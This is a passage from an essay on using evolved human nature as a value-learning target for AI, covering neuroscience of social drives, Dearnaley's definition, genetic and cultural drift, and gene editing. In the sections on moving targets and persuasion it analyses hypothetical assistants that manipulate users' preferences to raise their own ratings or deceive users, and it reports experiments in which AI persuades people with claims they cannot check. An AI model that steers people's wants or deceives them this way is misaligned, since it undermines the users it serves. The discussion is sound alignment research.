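Turner's argument makes it puzzling that nearly everyone cares about other people. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, sketches a possible explanation. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part, which genes specify in detail, contains the inborn drives. It can't interpret the concepts the learning part acquires, so the brain needs some way to connect the drives to those concepts.

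Byrnes thinks the connection starts with crude detectors. One might respond to anything that scuttles like a spider, so it would also respond to a harmless centipede. Others respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. When a detector fires, the steering part produces a reaction and draws attention to whatever set the detector off. The learning part then associates the reaction with what the person is now thinking about, rather than with the daydream the spider interrupted. Later, the thought alone can produce the reaction, which is why people get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them.

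Byrnes adds a more speculative step to get from reactions to sympathy. Nadia's brain has been learning all her life which of her thoughts go with which of her feelings. He suggests that when she notices another person, her brain briefly stops attending to her own body. If she sees her sister wince, the idea of pain becomes active, and the steering part receives the signal that normally indicates Nadia's own pain. But the steering part has also detected that she is thinking about another person, so it can treat the signal as information about her sister.

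What happens next depends on whether Nadia regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake. In a simplified form, let $p$ be the pleasure the other person seems to feel (negative for displeasure), $f$ a number that is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and $a$ how important the encounter seems. The reward that Nadia gets is then

$$r = a \times f \times p$$

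Suppose Nadia's sister bites into a bun and looks delighted, so $p = 0.8$, with $f = 1$ and $a = 0.5$. Nadia's reward is 0.4. If the sisters had fallen out so badly that $f = -1$, the same smile would give Nadia a reward of −0.4, and she would rather see her sister burn her tongue on the bun. One inborn circuit could therefore produce both compassion and spite.

Byrnes thinks the circuit could also make people want others to like them. It responds strongly when somebody looks at Nadia or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. She is therefore often rewarded for the pleasure people take in *her*, and learns to seek it. This could explain how she came to value the buns so much, since both the sugar and her sister's approval rewarded her.

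Byrnes says he is very confident about the division of the brain and the crude detectors, but much less confident about the particular social drives, which he calls oversimplified at best. In *Social status part 2/2*, he adds that all inborn drives are much stronger in some people than in others. A reader of his follow-up, *Social drives 2*, doubts that a wish for approval explains why people enforce norms. The reader argues that this wish could keep an existing norm going but something else must have started it, and that people enforce even harmless norms about clothes.

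The drives don't rank many outcomes by themselves. An AI that had learned the formula would know that Nadia wants her friends to be happy, but not who her friends are. Two people with identical circuits could rank "Nadia's sister is happy" and "Nadia's sister is miserable" in opposite orders, because one likes her and the other doesn't. To get a ranking from the drives, the AI would have to add what each person has learned.

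### Mammalian values as a starting assumption

One way to use the drives is to give them to the AI as a first guess. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three parts: values that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They describe the first part with a list from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who identify seven emotional systems in mammalian brains:

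- seeking, which drives exploration and the search for food
- rage
- fear
- lust
- care, especially for offspring
- panic and grief, as when a young animal loses its mother
- play

Sarma and Hay propose these as the assumption an AI starts from when it observes people, without claiming that they are human values. This is meant to let the AI learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. As an example of such a mistake, they describe a domestic robot that correctly infers that the family dog is nutritious, but doesn't realise that the family is attached to it, and cooks it for dinner.

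The right starting assumption would let the robot learn from fewer observations. Suppose it is deciding whether the family keeps the dog for company or for meat, and will cook it or rule out cooking it only when it is 99% sure, which means odds of 99 to 1. Each time it sees someone play with the dog or walk it, the odds in favour of company double. If it starts at even odds, it needs seven observations, because $2^6 = 64$ is too low and $2^7 = 128$ is enough. If it has learned about care and play in mammals, it might start at 19 to 1 in favour of company and need only three ($19 \times 2^3 = 152$).

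The same assumption slows the robot's learning in a household that keeps its animals for meat. If each relevant observation doubles the odds in favour of meat, a robot that starts at 19 to 1 in favour of company needs 11 observations to become 99% sure that the animals are kept for meat, instead of the seven it would need from even odds. But it does eventually find out, which is the main advantage of using evolved nature as a starting assumption and not as the target. If "people keep animals for company" were part of the target, no evidence about this family could correct it.

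Sarma and Hay also hope that people share more values than it seems. They borrow a distinction from negotiation theory between a position, which is what someone demands, and the value behind it. If one friend wants Indian food because it's spicy and another wants Italian because of the noodles, Thai food would satisfy both. An AI that understood people's values might find similar solutions to much bigger conflicts. That would be very useful where it works, but it requires an option that satisfies both sides. Two siblings who each want to live in their late mother's house may understand each other's reasons perfectly and still not want to share it.

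Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest another division, which separates the reward systems that all mammals share from those with specifically human elaborations, such as storytelling and giving gifts, and puts the results of human deliberation and culture in a third group. They also warn that many findings in psychology and biology have failed to replicate, and they began collecting suggestions for studies to repeat. The warning matters less for a starting assumption than it would for a target, because a learner can recover from a false assumption.

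### Dearnaley's definition

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* more ambitiously proposes that evolved human nature should define what the AI is trying to learn. Dearnaley begins with tools such as a beaver's dam, which biologists can treat as part of the beaver's extended phenotype, Richard Dawkins's term for the effects an animal's genes have outside its body. Selection shapes dam-building for the good of beavers, and the dam has no fitness of its own. Dearnaley argues that an AI is also a tool. Although it is intelligent, people construct it and it does not evolve, so they can build it to care about their interests and not its own.

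Dearnaley then asks whose interests the AI should serve. A beaver dam serves one family, but humans live in large groups whose members are mostly not close relatives, and have evolved a sense of fairness. He concludes that an AI should count every member of society equally. In a world where everybody trades with everybody else, he takes society to mean all of humanity and, to some extent, its dogs and cats.

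He then defines human values as whatever evolved adaptations humans have "about outcome preferences". His examples include liking flowers, seashores, temperatures of around 24°C, honesty and some freedom. Some of these adaptations concern what a person wants for herself, which may include all the money in the local bank. Others are compromises that allow people to live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to somebody else. On this view, an AI is aligned if its goals are the same as these preferences or at least always compatible with them.

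The comparison with dams doesn't support this definition as well as it seems to. Beavers build dams because dams helped their ancestors leave descendants, so by that comparison an AI should increase people's fitness. Dearnaley avoids this conclusion by adding the engineer's assumption that a tool should satisfy its users. That is the better standard, but it comes from engineering, not biology. The definition does not depend on his claim about AIs, so someone who thinks an AI might have interests that matter could still agree with him about what human values are.

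Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology can't yet provide the details. He says that much of the field consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test, and that learning human values in full would require people and AIs to more or less complete it, probably along with psychology and neurology, and perhaps economics. He claims to offer a definition of what they would be looking for and an existing science in which to look for it. He thinks that science has already established enough for an AI to learn that it shouldn't kill everyone.

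Dearnaley's definition is hard to apply to Nadia's sweet tooth. The taste for sugar is an evolved preference about outcomes, but so is the wish to stay alive, and he thinks the capacity to overrule an instinct after reflection is also an adaptation. All three belong to the target, and they conflict over whether she should eat the third bun. Dearnaley imagines an AI asking whether to respect the tastes people have, the tastes they would have if evolution had caught up with modern life, or some compromise, or whether to invent a better weight-loss drug. He says evolutionary psychology doesn't settle this. If there is no easy fix, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would say if they knew more, thought faster and were "more evolved", though only up to a point.

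That is very close to CEV, as a commenter pointed out. Dearnaley largely agreed, replying that he sees extrapolation as necessary mainly where evolved values have stopped working well. So his target starts with evolved preferences and replaces them with the values people would endorse on reflection where those preferences no longer work well.

### How much a partial ordering leaves open

A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, but Dearnaley thinks that evolved moral intuitions yield only an approximate partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. People have clear moral intuitions about whether an AI should kill everyone, but few or none about quantum mechanics or the geography of Jupiter's moons, since nothing like these subjects came up in the ancestral environment.

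Suppose an AI is advising a government on sugar, and there are four possible outcomes:

- A: people eat as much sugar as they like.
- B: the government taxes sugary food.
- C: the government bans sugary food.
- D: an AI kills everyone.

If we ignore ties, there are $4! = 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways to rank these. Suppose that everyone puts D last because of evolved intuitions, and that people share no other preference about them. Then only the order of A, B and C is open, and $3! = 6$ rankings remain:

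$$ABCD,\quad ACBD,\quad BACD,\quad BCAD,\quad CABD,\quad CBAD$$

The partial ordering rules out 18 of the 24 rankings but settles only three of the six pairs, all of which include D. An AI that would ban sugar and one that would never restrict it both pass Dearnaley's test. He accepts this and says designers would still have many good choices to make.

More agreement would leave fewer rankings to choose from. If everyone also preferred A to C, only three would remain. People agree much more about some subjects than about sugar policy. According to Miller, most people in most cultures think that murder is worse than assault, assault is worse than theft, and theft is worse than voluntary trade. Those judgements leave only one of the 24 possible rankings of the four acts. The partial ordering could therefore guide a criminal court quite well in comparing these offences, but it gives a finance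 ministry little help.

To recommend a policy, the AI needs a way to choose among the remaining six rankings. It could use the society's circumstances. Dearnaley expects a flexible species to form societies that suit their conditions, and he notes that they tend to tolerate bad habits when little is at stake and turn to warning labels and social pressure when more is at stake. If that pattern is an evolved rule that people share, it might favour the tax in a country with a lot of diabetes. But the rule doesn't specify how much diabetes would justify the tax, and people who agree on the rule can disagree about that.

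Voting treats everyone equally, as Dearnaley's appeal to fairness requires, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose a third of the population ranks the outcomes $ABCD$, a third $BCAD$ and a third $CABD$. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent and agrees with the evolved one.

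The AI could also follow what people would choose on reflection, what their local culture has taught them, or what its designers think best. Any of these might work, but the finished ranking would then be only partly evolved, and the part that decides the sugar policy would come from reflection, culture or the designers.

### Risk and the strength of preferences

Even a complete ranking would not be enough for an AI that has to take risks. An AI that follows Dewey's rule multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so it has to know how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the government currently taxes sugar (outcome B, worth 0). The AI has a plan that would make the tax unnecessary and lead to A, worth 1, but with a 0.1% chance of D. If D is worth −100, the expected value of the plan is

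$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-100) = 0.899$$

which is better than keeping the tax. If D is worth −10,000, the expected value is about −9, and the AI should drop the plan. Both sets of numbers put A above B and B above D. An AI could therefore share everyone's view that killing all humans is the worst outcome and still take a one-in-a-thousand chance of it for the sake of cheaper biscuits.

As a safeguard, Dearnaley gives some goals priority. He thinks extinction is almost as bad as anything can be, and that an AI should treat survival as a hard constraint and pursue human flourishing within it. He also wants it to avoid irreversible choices that people might regret. This would rule out the plan above. But almost any large project changes the risk of extinction slightly, so an AI that refused to accept any increase could do very little. Somebody has to choose an acceptable level of risk,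 because "D is worst" doesn't specify one.

Miller (2022), in *The heterogeneity of human value types*, thinks it is a mistake to put even one person's values on a single scale. He imagines a working mother who tells her AI that she likes chocolate croissants, cobalt-blue silk dresses, promotions at work, going to Mass and her baby being safe. She uses the same verb for all of them, but she would treat these preferences very differently if they conflicted.

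Miller lists six ways kinds of value differ. People will trade some values against others but refuse to trade certain values at all. Some values, such as keeping a religion's food rules, are good clues to a person's other values. People exaggerate some in public, especially political and religious ones, but have little reason to lie about whether they like an aisle seat. Kinds of value also differ in how heritable they are, how they spread from person to person, and how much they change with age.

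The refusal to trade is the hardest thing to represent on a single scale. Suppose an AI is catering for a wedding and gives a score of −50 to a Muslim guest eating pork without knowing it. Using pork stock would make the soup 1 point better for each of 100 other guests. If the AI can make only one soup, it adds up the scores, gets 100 − 50 = 50, and deceives the Muslim guest. Changing −50 to −500 only raises the number of guests needed to outweigh her. Most people would say that the AI had misunderstood what kind of rule the ban on pork is.

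Miller goes too far when he says that utility theory can't distinguish very well between a person who is vegan for her health and one who is vegan for ethical reasons. A utility function that covered every outcome would distinguish them, because the first might buy leather shoes and the second would not. But no learner will ever see every choice a person could make. Knowing what kind of value is behind a person's diet would help the AI predict whether she would buy leather shoes, and recognise a rule that no amount of extra soup can outweigh.

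### When people's values conflict

A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* objected that human values conflict all the time, and that there is more evidence for their incoherence than for almost anything else. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values that the great majority of people share because they have the same genetic adaptations. It doesn't settle questions on which people disagree, which is one reason it yields only a partial ordering.

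This makes the definition consistent, but the commenter replied that a value should at least allow someone to make a decision. Many of Dearnaley's clearest examples, such as flowers and mild weather, are things that people can usually enjoy without getting in one another's way. The commenter thought that where people can't all have what they want, they split closer to 50–50. That is only an impression from politics, and the agreement about murder and theft counts against it. But people mostly want an AI's help with decisions that aren't obvious, and the definition probably won't settle those.

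People can also conflict because they share a preference. If two children need a kidney transplant and there is only one kidney, each mother wants her own child to live. This shared drive leads them to rank the two possible outcomes in opposite orders, so it gives the AI no shared ranking. Miller expects such conflicts to last as long as living things compete for limited resources, because natural selection can't produce a world in which everybody's interests coincide. Dearnaley can appeal to the evolved compromises in his definition, such as fairness, which might favour a waiting list or a lottery. Fairness does rule out giving the kidney to the more insistent mother, but the mother at the top of the list and the mother at the bottom may well disagree about which of the two procedures is fair.

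Dearnaley says he has not specified how to handle disagreement when 96–98% of people share certain values genetically and the other 2–4% carry different versions of the genes.

For some preferences, the AI could treat people differently. If 3% of people were born disliking sweet things, it could offer them cheese. This would extend the conditional rules that Dearnaley already allows for differences in upbringing. Treating people differently doesn't help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as how to allocate kidneys fairly. If the target includes only what everybody shares, a very small minority can remove almost anything from it. Including whatever 96% share means the AI will sometimes impose a value on millions of people who were born without it.

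The problem grows with the length of the list. Suppose the target contains 50 preferences, that 97% of people share each one, and that having one makes a person neither more nor less likely to have another. The proportion who share all 50 is

$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

On these assumptions, nearly four out of five people would disagree with at least one item in the target, even though nearly everyone would agree with each item. Real preferences probably come in clusters, which would raise the proportion of people who agree with the whole list. But a more detailed target would need more items, and each one that isn't universal would lower that proportion.

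## Whether the target stays the same

An AI that starts learning human values today might still be in use in fifty years, so premise 4 requires a target that stays the same for at least that long. It also requires that the AI not change the target by persuading people or altering the conditions they live in. Genes change far more slowly than learned values, and persuasion can't change them.

### Genetic change

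An allele is one version of a gene. Suppose that each copy of some allele leaves, on average, 2% more copies in the next generation than the rival version does. Let $p_t$ be the allele's share of all copies after $t$ generations, and let $s$ be its advantage. Then, approximately,

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + s\,t$$

For an allele that starts at 1%, the first term on the right is $\ln(0.01/0.99)$, or about −4.6. At 50%, the left-hand side is 0. With $s = 0.02$, rising from 1% to 50% takes 4.6/0.02 = 230 generations, or about 6,400 years at 28 years each. An allele spreads fastest near 50%, but even from there it would reach only about 51.8% after a century.

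The best-known recent case is lactase persistence, the ability to digest the sugar in milk as an adult. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, compared DNA from ancient and living people in five regions of the world. They estimate that selection for the European lactase variant was strong until about 100 generations (roughly 2,800 years) ago and then declined. So a variant's past advantage is a poor guide to how far it will spread.

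A larger study suggests that selection has affected many more genes. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over 18,000 years. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably favoured one allele, and they project at least 3,800 in total. Colbran and her co-authors found only 31 across all five regions. Colbran's team attributes such differences mainly to how strict each study's test is, and acknowledges that even in Europe its method would miss about half of the alleles with a 2% advantage.

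The number of selected alleles is therefore uncertain, but they clearly spread slowly. Akbari and colleagues report a median selection strength of 0.86%. Because they measure time in units of two generations, this corresponds to $s = 0.0043$ in the formula above. At that rate, an allele needs about 1,070 generations, or 30,000 years, to rise in frequency from 1% to 50%.

Most of the strongest signals of selection also have little to do with what people want. Akbari and colleagues found them concentrated in genes that affect immunity and inflammation, with no clear excess in genes that affect behaviour. One exception is ADH1B, a gene that affects how the body breaks down alcohol. In the European and Near Eastern data, selection favoured an allele that is associated today with a lower risk of alcoholism. In East Asia, Colbran and colleagues found that selection for another variant of the gene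 grew stronger between 100 and 150 generations ago.

Many alleles with tiny effects can also shift a trait together. Akbari and colleagues added up the alleles that predict people's scores on intelligence tests today, and found that the total rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years. The total for schizophrenia fell by the same amount. It is hard to say what selection was acting on, because intelligence tests are modern and the alleles behind the rise overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of diabetes. But these results make it more plausible that human psychology kept evolving after the Pleistocene, as Buller argued. They also make it less safe to assume, as Dearnaley has, that the genes behind people's moral and aesthetic instincts have changed little in 300,000 years. At that rate, however, the total for intelligence would shift by less than a hundredth of a standard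 deviation during a century of an AI's use.

Migration can change a population much faster than selection does. Akbari and colleagues estimate that steady selection in one direction caused only about 2% of the changes in allele frequency. A target defined by the genes of one country's residents could shift within decades as people moved in and out, even if the species as a whole hardly changed.

### Cultural change

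The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They compared countries' average answers to the 40 questions that every round of the survey had included, and found that countries moved further apart on 27 of them. The gaps widened most on questions about tolerance and obedience, such as whether homosexuality or divorce is justifiable.

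When researchers first surveyed Australia and Pakistan, similar shares of Australians (39%) and Pakistanis (32%) named obedience as an important quality in children. By the most recent surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

In Hong Kong, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% between 2000 and 2021. An allele with a 2% advantage would take about 77 generations, or some 2,100 years, to rise as much, which is about a hundred times as long as the cultural change took.

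Some evidence better supports a stable target. Jackson and Medvedev found that the divergence slowed over time. Among 33 countries that took part in all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but not significantly further apart in the 2010s. In Asia and Africa, average support for the more permissive answers hardly changed. But the study measured the distance between countries, so it could miss a value that changed by the same amount everywhere.

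The survey questions also cover topics people disagree about. None of them is about whether people want their children to live, presumably because nearly everyone would say yes. So the results are good evidence that attitudes to divorce and obedience change within a lifetime, but they provide little evidence about the values at the centre of Dearnaley's definition.

### The same genes in new surroundings

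Values can change quickly without any genetic change, because evolved mechanisms respond to people's surroundings. In the earlier example of a new town, fewer people would want a full larder if fewer children went hungry.

Evolutionary psychologists call values that arise in this way "evoked culture". Some of Jackson and Medvedev's results fit the idea, since countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the forty years. But in both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. If both populations follow one inherited rule, that rule must depend on much more than wealth.

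People may also copy those around them, as in Boyd and Richerson's model. During the survey period, countries' values became more like those of their neighbours, as one would expect if people learn from others nearby.

A designer could make the inherited rule the target and treat its current results as temporary. The rule would then be fixed in the first sense, since it stays the same over the relevant time. But an AI with enough influence over people's surroundings could still change what they want.

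### A learner that can move its target

People who worry about advanced AI often assume that an intelligent agent will protect its goals. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't now want anyone to die. One might expect a value learner to protect human values for the same reason.

Dearnaley has argued that this reasoning doesn't apply. The learner's goal is to serve whatever values humans have, so the goal stays the same when those values change. He compares the learner to someone who aims to wear the latest fashions and replaces her clothes every year without changing that aim. If she also edited the fashion magazines, she could make sure the next fashion was one she could easily afford. A value learner that can influence people has a similar reason to lead them towards wants that are simple and easy to satisfy.

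An example shows how the incentive arises. Tomas has one free evening a week, and an assistant plans it for him. He now likes dinner with friends and doesn't much care for a certain computer game. But if the assistant schedules the game for four weeks, he will come to love it and lose interest in the dinners. His ratings are as follows.

| Evening | Tomas now | Tomas after four weeks of the game |
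|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends | 6 | 3 |
| Computer game | 2 | 9 |
| Nothing arranged | 5 | 7 |

Suppose that the assistant tries to maximise the total of the ratings Tomas gives at the time. Over $T$ weeks, with $T$ at least 4, the two plans score

$$\text{dinners} = 6T, \qquad \text{game} = 4 \times 2 + 9(T-4) = 9T - 28$$

The game scores higher from the tenth week on, and over a year it earns 440 points while the dinners earn 312. The assistant never misunderstands Tomas, and by the end he really is more satisfied. But the assistant earned the extra points by replacing a preference it could have satisfied.

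Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two states of mind, where the person can't return to the original one. If the long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing the change. In Tomas's case, 9 is greater than 6, so the dinners are safe only if the AI plans over a short enough period.

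Dearnaley accepts limits to what people can become. He notes that some religious groups were so successful at suppressing the sex drive that they nearly died out. He also thinks that crude ways of changing people, such as lies or threats of eternal torture, do visible damage, so designers could forbid an AI to use them. That rule would be useful, but it wouldn't protect Tomas, because the assistant only suggested a game and never frightened him or lied to him.

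### Four baselines

Designers might try to remove the incentive by tying the AI to values it can't influence. Dearnaley considers several such baselines and finds problems with all of them.

The most obvious evolutionary account defines people's true values as those they would have if they had grown up as hunter-gatherers, in the conditions humans evolved in. But someone raised that way would have no considered views about pensions or virtual reality, and an AI often needs guidance on such things. Hunter-gatherer societies also differ a great deal from one another, so this definition doesn't identify a single set of values.

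A designer could instead target the values people hold just before superhuman AI arrives. These would be much easier to study, because people have left an enormous record of them on the internet. However, the record would soon be out of date on anything new. For example, someone who has never had the chance to edit her children's genes has probably not thought carefully about whether she would want to.

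This baseline would also preserve its generation's mistakes. When the World Values Survey first reached Australia, Australians on average considered divorce more unjustifiable than justifiable, rating it 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The latest average is 0.74. An AI whose target was fixed at the time of the first survey would now be enforcing a view that most of the country has given up.

Dearnaley finds it presumptuous for one generation to set the goal for all later ones. He considers averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived, of whom about one in fourteen is alive today. That would make the choice less self-serving but greatly increase the weight of beliefs from before modern science. The AI would also have to find out what people wanted in the distant past, for example in North America near the end of the ice age.

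Another option is to ask what people would value if AI weren't influencing them. This doesn't freeze anyone's opinions, since people in the imagined world would still change their minds. But we can't survey them, because they don't exist. If that world had no AI because its people had banned it, they would probably be more cautious than we are. If it had an AI built to leave people's values alone, the AI would still affect those values. Chess programs have changed how people play chess and how they think about it, though nobody designed them to change anyone's values.

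Carroll and colleagues need a baseline of this kind to define influence. They say that an AI influences a person's preferences if they develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. Researchers have tried to estimate this for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see. This seems feasible for a single app, because we can compare its users with people who don't use it, but much less feasible for an AI that has changed everyone's work, schooling and news.

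Finally, the AI could follow a running average of people's values over some period. Suppose that an AI moves the average view on some question by a steady amount $c$ each year. After $T$ years people's views have moved by $cT$, and their average over the last $N$ years has moved by

$$c\left(T - \frac{N}{2}\right)$$

With $c = 0.01$, people's views have moved by 0.5 after fifty years, and a twenty-year average of them has moved by 0.4. The average changes as fast as the views do, but ten years later. Dearnaley concludes that averaging delays the problem but doesn't solve it.

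He suggests relying on the genetic part of human values. Among the futures an AI could steer people towards, he wants it to choose one with a very low risk of human extinction. That future should also contain plenty of what people's evolved instincts approve of, such as happy children and gardens, and little of what offends those instincts. He thinks it would make little difference whether the AI took these instincts from people alive today or from everyone who has ever lived. This is an advantage over learned values, for which the choice of date matters a lot.

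Dearnaley expects that several quite different cultures could meet his standard, and he would leave the choice between them to cultural change, which the AI could influence. It also isn't clear that this standard would help Tomas. Dinner with friends appeals to an evolved liking for company and the game to an evolved liking for play, so the assistant could say that both plans suit human nature.

### Eight ways of counting preferences

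If a person's preferences change, an AI that serves them has to decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding. Each rule scores a whole course of events, which includes changes in the person's state of mind. The table applies the rules to Tomas over a year, assuming his tastes would stay the same if the assistant did nothing.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
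|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Tomas at each moment | Game (440 against 312) | It rewards changing him whenever that pays off later |
| Final reward | Tomas at the end of the year, judging all of it | Game (468 against 312) | It ignores what he wanted before he changed |
| Initial reward | Tomas now | Dinners (312 against 104) | It can keep him from ever changing his mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Tomas as he would have been without the assistant | Dinners (312 against 104) | It can't help him to improve on that course |
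| Constrained real-time reward | Tomas at each moment, provided that his tastes develop as they would have anyway | Dinners | It often permits very little action |
| Myopic reward | Tomas this evening | Dinners (6 against 2) | It overlooks later harm |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of Tomas the designers consider correct | It depends on their choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Tomas, each of whom must do at least as well as if the assistant had done nothing | Nothing | It often rules out all help |

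ParetoUD, the most cautious of the rules, stands for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability". It forbids a year of the game because Tomas now rates an evening of it at 2 and an evening with nothing arranged at 5. It also forbids a year of dinners, because the Tomas who loves the game would rate them at 3 and an unplanned evening at 7. No mix of the two satisfies both versions of Tomas. To do as well as with nothing arranged, the current Tomas would need at least three dinners for every game, while the Tomas who loves the game would need at least two games for every dinner. The assistant therefore has to do nothing, even though Tomas would welcome its help with the dinners and need never become the person who would object.

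Several rules work well for Tomas but badly for other people. Initial reward, for example, can preserve a preference that a person would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants and then serves those wants permanently. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking when he signs up, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

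Planning only one step ahead doesn't always prevent a system from influencing people either. In another of their examples, misleading headlines get more clicks today but gradually make readers distrust the site. A system that plans only one step ahead keeps choosing these headlines, while one that plans further ahead stops.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. But the AI in these examples already knows what people want and how their wants will change, so the difficulty would remain even if a value learner had perfect data.

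Evolved human nature would be a privileged reward, because designers would choose one standard and apply it regardless of what people came to want. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in the same category. A fixed standard removes one motive for changing people, since the AI gains nothing by making them easier to please. The AI may still change people while meeting the standard.

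A case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates this. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he knows that it won't make him happy. An AI committed to that ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he finds that he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because its standard hasn't changed. An AI that served evolved wants could likewise keep encouraging people to act on those wants, even when they had good reasons to resist them.

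### How well AI persuades people

Tomas's assistant only had to recommend a game, but an AI could also argue with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent evidence of how well it can do this. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, a persuader tried to change someone's view on a British policy question, and the person rated her agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

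The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom had won world championships. The debaters chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders.

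The advantage seems to come from how much an AI can write. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed people's views more, and it mattered little whether the claims were true. People were very poor at noticing when their partner said something false. This weakens Dearnaley's hope that damaging methods would be easy to spot, at least if designers relied on users to report them.

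The AI also affected what people did with small amounts of real money. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional fundraiser. Those who had talked to the AI gave almost 15 pence more on average.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they offered its participants another chance to donate and detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

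A conversation that typically took 14 minutes produced a lasting change of 1.9 points. One of the fastest cultural changes in Jackson and Medvedev's data was in Canadians' average view of homosexuality, which moved by 25 points on a 100-point scale in twenty years, or 1.25 points a year. The comparison is very rough because the questions and methods differ, but it suggests that one conversation can have a lasting effect about as large as a year or two of rapid cultural change, at least among people who agree to talk.

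Nobody knows whether the effects of many conversations add up. People who talk to an AI every day might change their views a lot, or they might learn to discount what it says. The participants in the experiments were discussing public policy with a stranger, and a view about policy is probably easier to change than an attachment to one's children. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that an AI can change some of the opinions a value learner would study, but they give no evidence that it can change evolved drives.

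An AI could influence people a great deal without changing those drives. If Tomas has an inborn wish for approval, an AI can't argue him out of it, but it may affect whose approval he seeks. A target that includes more of what people have learned is more useful as a guide to their lives, but it is also easier for an AI to change.

### Editing the genes

Gene editing would remove the main reason for expecting evolved drives to stay the same. Dearnaley thinks upbringing can change human psychology only within limits, but people who could rewrite the genes behind it could change it almost without limit. He expects advanced AI to make such editing practical, along with brain implants that could have similar effects.

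He tests the idea on psychopathy, supposing for the sake of argument that it is mostly genetic and that 2–4% of people have it. In a simpler version of his example, a single allele is responsible and makes up 3% of all copies of the gene. If the allele had a 2% fitness disadvantage, natural selection would take about 170 generations, or 4,800 years, to reduce it to 0.1%. Parents could do it in one generation by having the gene edited in every affected baby.

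Dearnaley predicts that most people would want to eliminate psychopathy, and that AIs built to serve human values would help them do it. He agrees with this change, but it makes him uneasy. Afterward, the AIs would be learning human values from a population without psychopaths. The majority would have permanently changed the target, and later generations would see no reason to object.

Many people would welcome that edit, but more could follow. Each generation could use the values it inherited to approve another edit, and so pass on slightly different values. After enough rounds, people might want things that would appal us, even though every edit had overwhelming support.

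Strategic pressures could also affect which edits people make. Dearnaley considers removing the capacity to see enemies as less than human, a capacity that makes it easier to kill them in war. A country that gave it up would be at a disadvantage against one that kept it, so he suggests an edit that would allow people to dehumanise only those who had done it first. If everyone had this edit, nobody would be the first to dehumanise others.

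Dearnaley gives one reason why human nature might stay roughly as it is. If civilisation collapsed, the survivors would need to live as hunter-gatherers again, so it would be prudent to keep bodies and minds suited to that life. Doing so would also preserve most evolved instincts. He admits that this is a weak guarantee, because people might be able to take a monthly pill that altered their minds. The old instincts would return when supplies ran out, but nobody would live by them until then.

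A designer could make the target immune to all this by defining it with a record of the genes people have now, which neither persuasion nor editing would change. But if our descendants edited out the taste for sugar, an AI that followed the record would still treat sweets as something they wanted. An AI that followed whatever genes people had at the time would avoid that mistake, but it would help choose its own target whenever it advised parents on which edits to make.

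## Whether evolved values deserve to be the target

Premise 5 is that evolved values deserve to guide what an AI does. A target could be fixed and rank outcomes clearly but still be a bad one to give a powerful machine. Machery's definition can't support this premise, since he denies that human nature is normative. Sartre thought that a person would still have to make her own decisions, however her drives were described.

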